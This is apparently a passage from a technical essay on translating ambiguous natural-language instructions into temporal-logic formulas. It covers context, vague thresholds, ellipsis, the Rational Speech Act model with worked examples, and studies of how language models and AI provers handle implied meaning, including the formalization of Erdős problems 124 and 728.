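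The requested action also narrows the domain. In 2004, the psychologists Craig Chambers, Michael Tanenhaus and James Magnuson tracked people's eye movements as they followed instructions such as "Pour the egg in the bowl over the flour." Listeners saw two eggs, one of them in a bowl, and an empty bowl. When both eggs were liquid, listeners took "in the bowl" to specify which egg. When the other egg was still in its shell, only one could be poured, so "the egg" was already clear. Listeners then looked more at the empty bowl, which suggests that they briefly took it for the destination. Likewise, if three of four crates are bolted to the floor, an employee will understand which one "move the crate" refers to, but a translator who doesn't know about the bolts will find four candidates.

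### Where "heavy" begins

Formalizing "If a crate is heavy, use the forklift" requires a threshold for "heavy". The formula is G(w ≥ θ → f), where w is the crate's weight in kilograms and f means using the forklift, but the sentence doesn't give θ. A translator with only the sentence might take "heavy" to mean heavier than the average crate. If the crates average 60 kg, the formula would then allow staff to carry 50 kg crates by hand, although the rule was probably meant to protect their backs.

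Listeners set such thresholds partly by comparing an object with others of its kind. In 2008, the psychologists David Barner and Jesse Snedeker showed four-year-olds nine unfamiliar objects called "pimwits", from one to nine inches high, and asked which were tall and which were short. Adding four taller or four shorter pimwits shifted the children's answers. Adding objects that looked different shifted the answers only when the experimenters called them pimwits too, so the name helped determine which objects the children compared. For a translator, this means that the threshold for a "heavy" crate can change when a company starts calling its small boxes "crates".

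Even with the right comparison and purpose, "heavy" has no exact boundary. Suppose the supervisor wants heavy crates on the forklift and light ones carried by hand. A single threshold of 25 kg treats crates of 24.9 and 25.1 kg differently, though she would probably accept either method for both. Two thresholds keep that tolerance:

G((w ≥ 30 → f) ∧ (w ≤ 15 → ¬f))

The formula lets the software choose in borderline cases, which are those between 15 and 30 kg. The two numbers still need a source, such as the company's lifting policy.

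Formalizing "soon" also requires knowing the length of a time step. If the controller takes one step a second, a deadline of three steps gives the conveyor three seconds to stop. At a hundred steps a second, the same deadline gives it 30 milliseconds, and stopping that fast may be physically impossible. Copying the formula unchanged to a faster controller therefore changes what "soon" means.

### Words borrowed from the previous sentence

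Speakers often leave out words that the listener can recover from what came before, which linguists call *ellipsis*. Suppose the supervisor says:

> Crate 1 must not come in until I have weighed it. Nor must crate 2.

Let m1 again stand for crate 1 arriving in the bay, and w1 for the supervisor weighing it. The first sentence is ¬m1 W w1, with W for "weak until". The second sentence has no main verb, and there are at least three ways to fill it in:

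| Formula | What it requires of crate 2 |
|---|---|
| G ¬m2 | it never comes in |
| ¬m2 W w1 | it stays out until she has weighed crate 1 |
| ¬m2 W w2 | it stays out until she has weighed crate 2 |

A translator who sees only "Nor must crate 2" and guesses "come in" gets the top formula, which bans the crate permanently. Copying the earlier formula and changing only the subject gives the middle one, which allows crate 2 in unweighed. Linguists call this the *strict* reading, because "it" still refers to crate 1. They call the bottom formula the *sloppy* reading, because "it" now refers to crate 2. Grammar permits both, but the sloppy reading makes more sense here because the supervisor presumably wants to know each crate's weight before it comes in.

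### Conventions of a trade or a text

A word can also have a settled meaning among the people who use it. "Remove duplicates" can mean turning [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] into either [1, 2, 3, 4] or [1, 3, 4]. Lahiri gives a one-line Python program as a typical response from a language model to this request. The program keeps one copy of each number, which is what programmers usually want and what suits a mailing list. But if the list holds entries to a competition that disqualifies anyone who enters twice, both copies of 2 must be removed, and a translator who knows only the programmers' convention gets it wrong.

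Lahiri formalizes the second reading with two conditions. Every number in the result must occur exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input must be in the result. These conditions correctly reject [1, 2, 3, 4], but they also accept [1, 1, 3, 4], which adds a duplicate, because they don't limit how often a number can occur in the result. Choosing the right reading doesn't guarantee a complete formula. This one also needs a condition that no number occurs more than once in the result.

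Mathematical texts often state their conventions once and then rely on them for hundreds of pages. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao et al., 2026) discusses a result about a vector space V from Sheldon Axler's textbook *Linear Algebra Done Right*, which is stated without specifying whether the scalars, the numbers that multiply vectors, are real or complex. Earlier in the book, Axler says that F, his symbol for the set of scalars, stands for either, so the result is meant to hold for both. ProofNet, a widely used set of formalized undergraduate mathematics, had a Lean version for complex scalars only. ProofNet-Verified, an edition corrected by experts, later replaced it with a version that covers both.

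The choice between real and complex scalars can decide whether a statement is true. Every linear map from a complex space of finite, nonzero dimension to itself has a nonzero vector that it only multiplies by a scalar. Rotation of the real plane by 90 degrees has no such vector. A prover working with complex scalars can use the fact about complex spaces, and its proof may then fail for the real spaces that Axler also had in mind. Proofs of later theorems about real spaces can't use a result stated only for complex ones.

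### How well models find the context

Feng and colleagues built a benchmark, FaithAlign, to test whether models can trace such dependencies. Each of its 460 items pairs an informal statement with a Lean version and includes the relevant source passages, the Lean definitions involved and any unstated assumptions that determine how the statement should be read. Four experts spent about eight person-months linking phrases to the corresponding Lean code and labelled each link faithful or unfaithful. One side of a link can be empty, for example when the Lean version omits a condition. Of the 4,982 links, 750 are unfaithful, and about a quarter involve context or assumptions.

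Models had to produce the links and then the labels. GPT-6 Astra did best of the eight models, with an F1 score of 47.8% for finding defects. F1 combines the share of reported defects that are correct with the share of actual defects found, and here it gives partial credit for marking roughly the right place. Astra did far better at judging whole items, with a balanced accuracy of 93.1%. One correctly spotted defect is enough to reject an item, so a model can reach the right verdict and still miss other defects. Astra found every defect in 34.3% of the defective items, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more.

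Links to context were especially hard. Astra failed to align 68.6% of the defective ones, even though its input included the relevant material. The strict scoring explains some of the errors, since a model that covers several small links with one broad link gets credit for only one. When Feng and colleagues allowed broad links, Astra's defect score rose to 55.8%, but it still missed many defects.

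A companion set of 146 items withholds the source passages and the assumptions. For 85 of them, what remains supports both a faithful and an unfaithful reading, so the correct answer is that faithfulness can't be determined. Astra gave that answer 28.2% of the time. When the researchers stated each reading explicitly, it judged both versions of an item correctly in 96.9% of cases. This suggests that it could judge the readings but usually failed to detect that both were possible.

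One of these items is Euclid's theorem that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The Lean version requires only that two sides be equal, so it includes equilateral triangles, which some authors count as isosceles but Euclid did not. When no convention was stated, Astra classified the Lean version as faithful in all three runs. It did better on a theorem about matrices from Serge Lang's *Algebra*. The Lean version assumed real entries, while Lang allows entries from any commutative ring, a much wider class of number systems. Astra classified this version's faithfulness as undecidable in all three runs.

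The researchers wrote the opposing readings themselves. Some are unusual, such as a logical language with uncountably many predicate symbols, and people might overlook some of these too. But people commonly disagree about the definition in the isosceles case, and it would be easy to guess wrong about it in ordinary work.

### Erdős problems 124 and 728

The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed more than a thousand problems, some of them ambiguous. Thomas Bloom, who collects the problems on a website, had to work out the most sensible version of the ambiguous ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. AI systems that attempt the problems at scale depend heavily on that work.

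In December 2025, a Google DeepMind team ran a research agent on the 700 problems that the site then listed as open (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Of the 200 candidate solutions that experts could grade, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the intended problem. The agent usually missed the intended problem because nobody had told it about the site's conventions. For example, mathematicians use "convolution" for two operations, one that combines terms whose positions add up to n and one that combines terms whose positions multiply to n, and the agent could confuse them. Checking the literature and the intended meaning took the team longer than any other step.

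Problem 124 shows how much a small difference in wording can matter. It concerns sets of bases, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. For any such set, can every sufficiently large whole number be written as a sum of powers of the bases, using each power of each base at most once?

The answer depends on whether 1, every base's zeroth power, counts. If it does, there is a short proof that begins by listing all the powers in order. For 3, 4 and 7, the list is 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on.

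1. Suppose the powers so far can make every number up to their total, T.
2. If the next power, x, is at most T + 1, then including x makes every number up to T + x.
3. For each base d, the powers smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1).
4. The fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, so T is at least x − 1. The condition in step 2 therefore always holds, and the sums never leave a gap.

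Without the 1s, the list for the same bases starts 3, 4, 7, 9. No sum gives 1, 2, 5, 6 or 8, so the argument fails at its first step. The problem also needs the hypothesis that no number greater than 1 divides all the bases. If every base were even, for example, every sum would be even too. That hypothesis is unnecessary when 1 counts as a power.

Erdős and three co-authors posed the harder version in a 1996 paper, with powers starting at a higher exponent and a hypothesis about common divisors. In 1997, Erdős alone published two problem collections that left out both conditions. Aristotle, Harmonic's AI system, proved the easier version in Lean in November 2025. In the discussion thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, which Nguyễn (2025) started, Bloom confirmed that the proof correctly solved a problem Erdős had posed, but said that it didn't appear to have any bearing on the harder one. Bloom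 speculated that Erdős may have miswritten the problem in 1997, but the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that Erdős and his co-authors had overlooked it.

Lean can't determine which version Erdős meant, and reading one of the 1997 collections more carefully wouldn't have settled it either, because the useful context was in another paper. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* now states the two versions separately in Lean and names the source of each, so a proof of one can't be mistaken for a proof of the other.

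Mathematicians revised the statement of problem 728 before accepting a solution. The problem is to find how large a + b − n can be when a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Without further limits, the answer is trivial, because if a and b both equal n, the two expressions are identical and a + b − n equals n, which can be arbitrarily large.

On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof of one version, produced by Aristotle from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. As Sothanaphan (2026) recounts in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, participants in the site's forum decided this was only a partial result, because the problem's wording was vague and the proof might not address what Erdős meant. They then agreed on the intended version. Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could handle that version too, and by 6 January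 Aristotle had produced a formal proof of it.

The revised Lean statement in Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728* requires a + b − n to lie between two chosen multiples of log n. The upper limit excludes the trivial solution once n is large, since n grows much faster than log n. According to a note beside the statement, the version on the website lacked this limit. Tao, one of the mathematicians in the discussion, described the problem as solved in the spirit that the site's community had reconstructed. His wording is careful, because the community had good mathematical reasons for its version but could not ask Erdős.

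### Recording the context

A translator can make these choices open to review by writing them down as explicit assumptions:

1. Mark each phrase whose meaning depends on something outside the sentence, including any gap where words are missing.
2. Beside it, write the value that the formula uses and where it came from, such as a quotation, someone's answer or the translator's own guess.
3. Give the value a name in the formula. A reviewer can find and change one definition of "heavy" more easily than the number 25 in six places.
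4. Add a case that another plausible value would treat differently.

For the examples in the warehouse and the competition, the record might look like this:

| Phrase | Assumption | Source | Case to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| all the crates | every crate in the building at six | supervisor's answer | a fifth crate arrives at noon |
| heavy | 30 kg or more; 15 kg or less is light | lifting policy | crates of 14, 20 and 31 kg |
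| soon | within three seconds, at one step a second | translator's guess | the same formula on a faster controller |
| nor must crate 2 | crate 2 waits for its own weighing | previous sentence | she has weighed only crate 1 |
| duplicates | every copy of a repeated entry | competition rules | [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] gives [1, 3, 4] |

Reviewers should first check the guesses about what phrases mean. Each guess should be written next to the phrase it explains, not in a general introduction, because the FaithAlign results suggest that a model can have the right passage available and still fail to connect it to the faulty part of the formula. Reviewers should also check the source. The DeepMind team found that the site's version of problem 75 was copied accurately from a paper in which Erdős had misstated the problem.

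As with the assumption that the conveyor is running, a runtime check is usually safer than a condition in the "if" part of the formula. With such a condition, the arrival of a fifth crate could mean that the software no longer has to follow any of the instruction.

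## Calculating which reading the speaker meant

Even a careful record of the context can leave a phrase with several plausible readings. The Rational Speech Act (RSA) model estimates how likely each one is. It calculates how probable the speaker's words would have been under each possible meaning, and gives more weight to the meanings for which those words were a good choice. The model puts Grice's account in numerical form and, like Grice, assumes that the speaker is trying to be understood.

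### The model in three steps

Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, build the model from a literal listener, a speaker who addresses that listener, and a pragmatic listener who reasons about the speaker. To apply it to "Move some of the crates", suppose that the supervisor has one of three wishes:

- *Leave the rest*: at least one crate has to move and at least one has to stay.
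- *Any number*: at least one crate has to move, and she doesn't mind how many more do.
- *All*: every crate has to move.

Suppose also that she can say only "some", "all" or "only some". "Some" literally fits all three wishes, since each requires at least one crate to move. "All" fits only the wish *all*, and "only some" fits only *leave the rest*.

The literal listener, L₀, knows what the words mean and nothing else. After an utterance u, this listener divides the probability evenly among the wishes w that it fits:

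L₀(w | u) = 1 / (number of wishes that u fits) if u fits w, and 0 otherwise

"Some" therefore gives each wish a probability of 1/3, while "all" and "only some" each make one wish certain.

The speaker, S₁, prefers utterances that would lead the literal listener to her actual wish without costing her much effort:

S₁(u | w) ∝ exp(α · (ln L₀(w | u) − C(u)))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so each utterance's probability is its value on the right-hand side divided by the total for all utterances. C(u) is the cost of the utterance. The *rationality parameter* α controls how reliably the speaker picks the best utterance. When α is close to 0, she chooses almost at random among the true utterances, and when it is large, she nearly always chooses the best.

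With α = 1 and no costs, the right-hand side is simply L₀(w | u). If the supervisor wants every crate moved, "all" has a weight of 1 and "some" a weight of 1/3, so she says "some" a quarter of the time. The full set of probabilities is:

| Her wish | says "some" | says "all" | says "only some" |
|---|---|---|---|
| leave the rest | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| any number | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| all | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |

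The pragmatic listener, L₁, works backwards from the utterance by Bayes' rule. P(w) is the *prior*, the probability of each wish before the supervisor spoke:

L₁(w | u) ∝ P(w) · S₁(u | w)

With equal priors, the "some" column gives weights of 1/4, 1 and 1/4. Dividing by their total, 3/2, gives probabilities of 1/6 for *leave the rest*, 2/3 for *any number* and 1/6 for *all*. *Any number* is the most probable because "some" was the only way to express it, whereas a more exact phrase was available for each of the other two wishes. This agrees with the result from exhaustification, in which "move some" meant that she doesn't require all of them to be moved, not that she forbids it.

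### Rationality, cost and priors

A higher α strengthens the inference. With α = 4, the weight of "some" for *leave the rest* or *all* falls from 1/3 to (1/3)⁴ = 1/81, while the weight of the exact phrase stays at 1. The supervisor would say "some" for either wish once in 82 times, and the probability of *any number* rises to 82/84, about 0.98.

The cost term accounts for the effort of using longer phrases. *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?* (2024) uses the logarithm of the utterance's length as its cost. With α = 1, this divides each utterance's weight by its length. Counting length in words halves the weight of "only some", so a supervisor who wants to leave the rest says "some" two fifths of the time instead of a quarter.

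The prior can matter more than the cost. Suppose the production line usually needs a crate within reach, so the listener starts with 0.8 for *leave the rest* and 0.1 for each of the others. The results for all these settings, rounded, are:

| α | Cost of "only some" | Prior for *leave the rest* | Leave the rest | Any number | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1/3 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
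| 4 | none | 1/3 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 1 | ln 2 | 1/3 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| 1 | none | 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| 4 | none | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

In the fourth row, *leave the rest* is the most likely wish, even though her saying "some" lowered its probability from 0.8 to 0.62. Scontras and colleagues recommend comparing the model's result with what the prior and the literal meaning would give on their own, to keep the two influences separate. This comparison can help a translator decide how long a limit should last. If the reason for leaving a crate is the production line and not the word "some", the limit should be removed when the line is removed.

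The last two rows differ only in α, yet they favour different wishes. The result also depends on a less visible choice, which is to give the prior only to the pragmatic listener. If the supervisor assumes that even a literal listener knows about the production line, "some" becomes a reasonable way to say *leave the rest*, and the probability of that reading in the last row rises from 0.09 to 0.70. The translator cannot tell from her sentence which version to use.

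### Choosing a formula

The most likely reading isn't always the best one to formalize, because some mistakes cost more than others. Let B stand for b1 ∧ b2 ∧ b3 ∧ b4, meaning that all four crates are in the bay. The candidates for the crate half of the instruction are:

- *At least one*: G(a → F(m1 ∨ m2 ∨ m3 ∨ m4)).
- *With a limit*: the same formula together with G((a ∧ ¬B) → X ¬B), which forbids bringing in the last crate while the alarm is sounding.
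- *All*: G(a → (F m1 ∧ F m2 ∧ F m3 ∧ F m4)).

For illustration, say that it costs 12 if the production line runs out of crates, 3 if a crate stays outside when she wanted it in, and 1 if the formula demands unnecessary work or forbids something harmless. The expected loss of a formula is its loss under each wish multiplied by the probability of that wish, all added up. With equal priors and no utterance costs, the results are:

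| Formula | Loss if *leave the rest* | Loss if *any number* | Loss if *all* | Expected loss, α = 1 | Expected loss, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least one | 12 | 0 | 3 | 2.50 | 0.18 |
| with a limit | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1.17 | 1.01 |
| all | 12 | 1 | 0 | 2.67 | 1.12 |

At α = 1, the formula with a limit is the best choice, even though there is only a one in six chance that she wants the rest left. Adding the limit reduces the loss by 12 if she wants the rest left, increases it by 1 if she doesn't mind, and makes no difference if she wants all of them moved. So the limit is worth adding unless *any number* is more than 12 times as likely as *leave the rest*. In this example that ratio is 1 + 3^α, so adding the limit is better whenever α is below about 2.2. The translator only needs a good reason to think α is above or below that value.

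The losses also depend on how the software chooses among the actions the formula permits. The 12 in the top row is correct only if the software would clear every crate when permitted to. If it instead moved as few crates as possible, the entry would drop to 0 and the limit would prevent no loss. The table can also include a row for asking the supervisor, with the burden of the question as its loss.

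### Do listeners reason about speakers?

*Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) tested the model on sets of three objects, such as a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. If someone says "blue", the model favours the blue square, because a speaker who meant the blue circle could have said "circle". With equal priors, the blue square has a probability of 0.6 and the blue circle 0.4.

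The experiment had 745 participants in three groups, and each person completed one trial. The first group bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object. The second bet on which object a speaker meant by a given word. The third bet on which object a speaker meant by a word the participants didn't know, which measured how much each object stood out and supplied the prior. Frank and Goodman fixed α at 1 and gave every word the same cost, so they had no parameters to adjust to the data. The model's predictions correlated with the bets at 0.98 for speakers and 0.99 for listeners. Without the easy cases, where the model predicted 0% or 100%, the correlation for listeners was still 0.87.

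The close fit suggests but doesn't establish that listeners reason about speakers, because a simpler model fits too. Frank and Goodman found that the prior alone barely predicted the listeners' bets (r = 0.19), but they didn't compare RSA with a literal listener, who combines the prior with the word's literal meaning. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, made that comparison in three experiments and found that RSA did no better. They also point out that reasoning about the speaker could single out the object in only about 17% of the original trials. In most of the others, the word either identified the object by itself or left it ambiguous even with such reasoning.

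To rule out boredom, they told participants in the last experiment that a supervillain had planted a bomb and that they had to help disarm it. The 811 participants rated this version as more engaging, but their answers changed little. Participants saw a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot. Of those given the word "blue", 61% chose the blue boot, as RSA predicts. The same reasoning leads to the blue boot when the word is "boot", since someone who meant the green one could have said "green", but only 37% chose it. Over all three experiments, listeners showed signs of reasoning about the speaker in 2 of 24 conditions.

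These games give people little reason to think about the speaker, a stranger who says only one word. *Knowledge and Implicature* (Goodman and Stuhlmüller, 2013) included more of a story. In one version, the letters that Laura's company receives almost always contain cheques, and three letters have arrived today. Laura says how many of them she has looked at, and that some of the letters have cheques inside. The 50 participants divided $100 among the possible numbers of letters with cheques, from zero to three.

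When a speaker knows only part of the facts, the model averages the usefulness of each utterance over all the situations she considers possible. If Laura has checked two letters and found two cheques, she can't say "all", because the third letter might be empty. She will say "some" whatever the third letter holds, so a listener learns almost nothing about that letter from the word. As the model predicts, participants bet less on three cheques than on two when Laura had looked at every letter, but not when she had looked at only one or two.

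A second experiment, with another 50 people, used number words. When Laura had looked at two letters and said that one had a cheque, participants bet less on three cheques than on one, but not significantly less on two. A rule that cancelled the implicature whenever the speaker lacked full knowledge wouldn't predict this partial effect.

The predictions correlated with the average bets at 0.96, but the researchers had fitted α (3.4) and the prior to the same data. They had also left out trials in which participants misjudged how much Laura knew. When they included every trial and used each participant's own stated prior and judgement of Laura's knowledge, the correlation was 0.95. These are the most useful RSA experiments for a translator because they treat the speaker's knowledge as a matter of degree instead of assuming that the speaker is well informed.

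### When the prior is too strong

The basic model can also go badly wrong. *Exhaustivity and anti-exhaustivity in the RSA framework* (Cremers, Wilcox and Spector, 2022) describes a customer, Alex, who can buy a sandwich alone or with soup at a discount. If the soup is practically free, people expect her to take both. When someone asks what she ordered, she answers, "The sandwich."

Most people would conclude that Alex probably skipped the soup. With a strong enough prior that she bought soup, however, the basic model makes soup *more* likely after her answer than before it. The literal listener already expects soup, so "the sandwich" is a short way for Alex to convey that she bought both, whereas if she had skipped the soup, she would have good reason to say so explicitly.

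The researchers measured each participant's expectation about the soup, then asked for a new estimate after Alex's answer. Only 15 of 147 estimates went up, and these looked like random errors. In a separate group, 72 people had to describe an order of both items, and none answered with just "the sandwich". A translation tool built on the basic model could therefore misread what users say because of a confident guess about what they want.

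Cremers and colleagues fitted nine versions of the model, and the basic one did worst. Two tied for best: one allows the listener to doubt that the speaker shares the prior, and the other includes "only the sandwich" among the possible literal meanings of "the sandwich". Their fitted values of α were 3.9 and 0.68. In the basic model for the crates, these values would give *any number* probabilities of 0.97 and 0.61, and the best formula changes between them, at α = 2.2. The versions also use α slightly differently, which is another reason not to copy a value from an experiment into a translation tool.

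Priors don't transfer safely either. Frank and Goodman measured theirs on different people from the listeners whose bets they predicted, although both groups came from the same online pool. A prior for the supervisor's wishes might come from online volunteers or other warehouses' records, but neither would show that her production line needs a crate nearby. The speaker's skill matters as well. *Beliefs About the Speaker’s Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* reports this effect with children and adults as speakers. A listener who uses the same α for everyone will read too much into the words of someone who chose them carelessly.

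### Who supplies the alternatives

The crate calculation depends on a list of utterances that contains no exact phrase for *any number*. Adding "one or more, as you like", which fits only that wish, gives each wish its own exact phrase. If longer utterances carry no penalty, the supervisor is then equally likely to say "some" for any of the wishes, and the listener assigns each a probability of 1/3, whatever the value of α. Dividing each utterance's weight by its number of words restores part of the inference, with probabilities of 0.30 for *leave the rest*, 0.51 for *any number* and 0.19 for *all*.

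Researchers usually write the list of alternatives themselves, but can also collect it from participants. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression*, generate it with a language model instead. Their systems use separate calls to the model to propose alternatives and to evaluate them, and ordinary code to combine the results according to a theory of how listeners reason.

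One of their tests uses sentences like "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die". Listeners tend to infer that something about the killing was unusual, because "killed" would have been simpler. The system uses the language model to predict how people would normally describe each possible event, and rules out an event if there is a simpler way to describe it. It chose the expected meaning about 80% of the time for both plain and roundabout sentences. When asked directly, the same language model was almost always right about the plain sentences and almost always wrong about the roundabout ones.

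Human raters found the proposed alternatives about as natural as suitable hand-written ones. The model's evaluations were less reliable. Its judgements of which phrase was simpler depended heavily on the prompt's wording, and in another test the system often kept refining a description that already identified its object. Both tests used GPT-3.5, so current models may well evaluate better.

A language model could easily make an evaluation error with the crates too. Moving every crate is acceptable under *any number*, so the model might judge that the instruction "all" fits that wish. This confuses what she would accept with what the words require. With the original three utterances, equal priors and α = 1, this mistake would lower the probability of *any number* from 0.67 to 0.38, the same as *all*.

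An explicit calculation may add little to a language model that already interprets well. In *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025), models played a game in which one player gives a clue, such as "early winter", for a point on a scale from hot to cold, and the other guesses the point. Adding a Rational Speech Acts (RSA) calculation, using alternatives the model generated, significantly improved the clues but not the accuracy of the guesses. The best models already guessed about as well as people. Interpreting an instruction is more like guessing than giving clues, so the main benefit for a translator may be that a reviewer can see and challenge the priors and alternatives.

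### Evidence from what the speaker does

A speaker's actions can help distinguish readings that the words leave open. Suppose that just before giving the instruction, the supervisor sets one crate beside the production line. The listener multiplies the weight of each wish by the probability that she would do this if she had that wish. If she is eight times as likely to do it when she wants the rest left, this has the same effect as raising the prior for that wish to 0.8, and with α = 1 *leave the rest* again gets 0.62.

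*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant called CLIPS that works this way. CLIPS assumes that a person makes a plan for both of them, carries out her own part and tells the assistant some of its part. For each possible goal, CLIPS calculates how likely her actions would be if she had that goal, and a language model scores how likely her words would be.

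In their main test, a player wants one of four gems, most of them behind locked doors. She might ask for a red key when there are three, and her movements show which gem she is heading for and so which key she needs. If she asks for one key but the route takes two, CLIPS fetches both. The results over 30 such problems, with 100 people as a comparison, were:

| | Probability given to the true goal | Share of chosen help that was correct |
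|---|---|---|
| CLIPS, using words and actions | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| words only | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| following the words literally | – | 0.58 to 0.65 |
| human participants | 0.67 | 0.83 |

CLIPS also beat these alternatives on 25 household tasks, such as setting a table. But the tests suited CLIPS, because there were at most a dozen goals and the simulated person who finished each task normally followed the kind of joint plan that CLIPS assumes.

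An assistant like CLIPS must not treat its own behaviour as evidence about the person's plan. If it has stood still so far and assumes she planned for that, it will conclude that she has a goal she needs no help with. CLIPS therefore updates its estimates using only what she does and says and how the situation changes.

CLIPS chooses its actions by expected cost, much as one chooses a formula from the loss table. In one problem, the player asks it to unlock a red door, but there are two. It opens the one that leads to both of the gems she might want, so it can help without knowing which she is after. Similarly, in the warehouse, moving three crates and leaving one satisfies both the *leave the rest* and *any number* readings.

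The version that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested can't ask questions, and it has to consider every possible goal in turn. They note that this becomes impractical when there are many goals, plans and commands.

### Programs from examples

RSA also applies when the user gives examples instead of words. Many programs usually fit a handful of examples, and a pragmatic synthesizer, a tool that writes the program, considers why the user chose these ones. Pu, Ellis and colleagues (2020), in *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication*, illustrate the idea with a row of four cells in which some unbroken run is filled. The user reveals that cells 2 and 3 are filled, in that order. Four runs fit, and a literal listener gives each a probability of 0.25:

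| Run | 2–3 | 1–3 | 2–4 | 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal listener | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Pragmatic listener | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The pragmatic listener gives 2–3 a slightly higher probability than the other runs, because someone with a longer run in mind would have been more likely to reveal a cell at its far end. The runs 1–3 and 2–4 are mirror images, and their probabilities differ only because the model takes the order of the examples into account. With probabilities this close, the synthesizer needs to show its guess and let the user correct it.

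In the user study, 48 participants placed coloured symbols one at a time on a 7 × 7 grid until a robot reproduced a target pattern. After each symbol, the robot displayed its best guess from 17,976 possible programs. Participants worked with both a literal robot and a pragmatic one. They needed 2.8 fewer symbols on average with the pragmatic robot, and 77% found it easier to work with. Some said that the pragmatic robot could work out a pattern's size from opposite corners, whereas for the literal robot they also had to mark blank cells around the edge.

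A hand-written preference for simpler patterns might achieve much of this. In a simulation, the pragmatic listener needed 3.34 symbols per pattern, and a literal listener with such a preference needed 3.8. Even that small difference may overstate the pragmatic listener's advantage, because the simulated user chose examples exactly according to that listener's model of users.

The calculation is also slow. With the obvious method, the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of programs. Pu and colleagues made the calculation much faster by storing intermediate results, but their method still needs a complete list of programs and examples. Later papers look for ways to reduce the computation. *Efficient Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Informative Specifications* (2022) pursues a more efficient method, *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* (2023)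 trains neural networks on generated examples, and *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* (2024) uses rankings to spread the computation over many uses.

There are infinitely many LTL formulas, so a translator can apply RSA only to a shortlist. If the right formula isn't on the shortlist, the probabilities of the formulas that are will still add up to 1.

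## How well language models carry implied meaning into formulas

A translator can also skip the probability calculation and ask a language model for the formula. To preserve an implied meaning, the model has to infer it and then write it into the formula, and it may do one without the other. For example, a model might correctly answer that someone who says "Keep the conveyor running unless the alarm sounds" probably wants the conveyor off during an alarm, but still write G(¬a → v), which allows it to run during one. Researchers have mostly tested these two abilities separately, on different sentences and with different models.

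### Recognizing what the speaker meant

Benchmarks that test whether models recognize implied meaning differ in how much the answer format helps. *PRAGREST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used four of them to test small open models. PRAGMEGA and METOQA are multiple choice. LUDWIG asks whether an indirect reply means yes or no, so guessing scores 50%. ALTPRAG has the model explain the implied meaning in its own words, and GPT-4.1 marks the explanation. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored 81.7% on PRAGMEGA and 82.7% on LUDWIG.

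The researchers then trained the model on questions it had written itself, teaching it to compare an utterance with what the speaker would have said if she had meant something else, much as an RSA listener does. Its scores rose to 85.8% and 86.5%, and it came within one percentage point of the human estimates on all three benchmarks that measure accuracy. A control version, trained the same way but without the instruction to compare alternatives, reached 84.6% and 84.3%. Comparing alternatives therefore added only a point or two, about the size of the standard errors.

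In *VakyArth*, Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared formats more directly, using 578 items in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In one task, five open models picked the best of four interpretations. In another, an inference task, they labelled a statement as following from the text, contradicting it or neither. Every model scored higher on multiple choice in every language, even though random guessing is less likely to be right with four options than with three. The inference task contained extra contradictions, so the format may not explain the whole gap.

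The models also had to translate utterances into English, and their scores on the other two tasks did not reliably predict their translation scores. This is a useful parallel to translation into logic, which also requires producing an output and not just choosing one. A standard automatic measure of translation quality often failed to detect that a fluent translation had lost an implicature.

The best evidence on presuppositions inside conditionals is the test set by Azin and colleagues. GPT-4o chose the right label 64% of the time without examples and 66% with them. It did worst when the "if" part was unrelated to the presupposition, as in "If the fire alarm sounds, stop the conveyor". For sentences of this type with "again", it was right only 35% of the time without examples, compared with 92% when the "if" part stated the presupposition. But the prompt asked whether the presupposition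 *must* be true given the sentence. A listener who infers that Scarlett has a brother from "If Scarlett finishes early, her brother will take her out" might still hesitate to say that this must be true, so the wording of the prompt may explain some of the errors.

These are small or old models. The closest result for a recent one is from FaithAlign, where GPT-6 Astra usually judged two readings correctly once they were spelled out but seldom detected the ambiguity unprompted.

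### From a sentence to a temporal formula

Current systems surround the language model with ordinary software. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, and Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGUARD*, describe two such pipelines, which between them have these stages:

1. **Name the propositions.** NeuroNL2LTL takes a list of definitions, such as v for "the conveyor is running". LTLGUARD lets the model choose the names.
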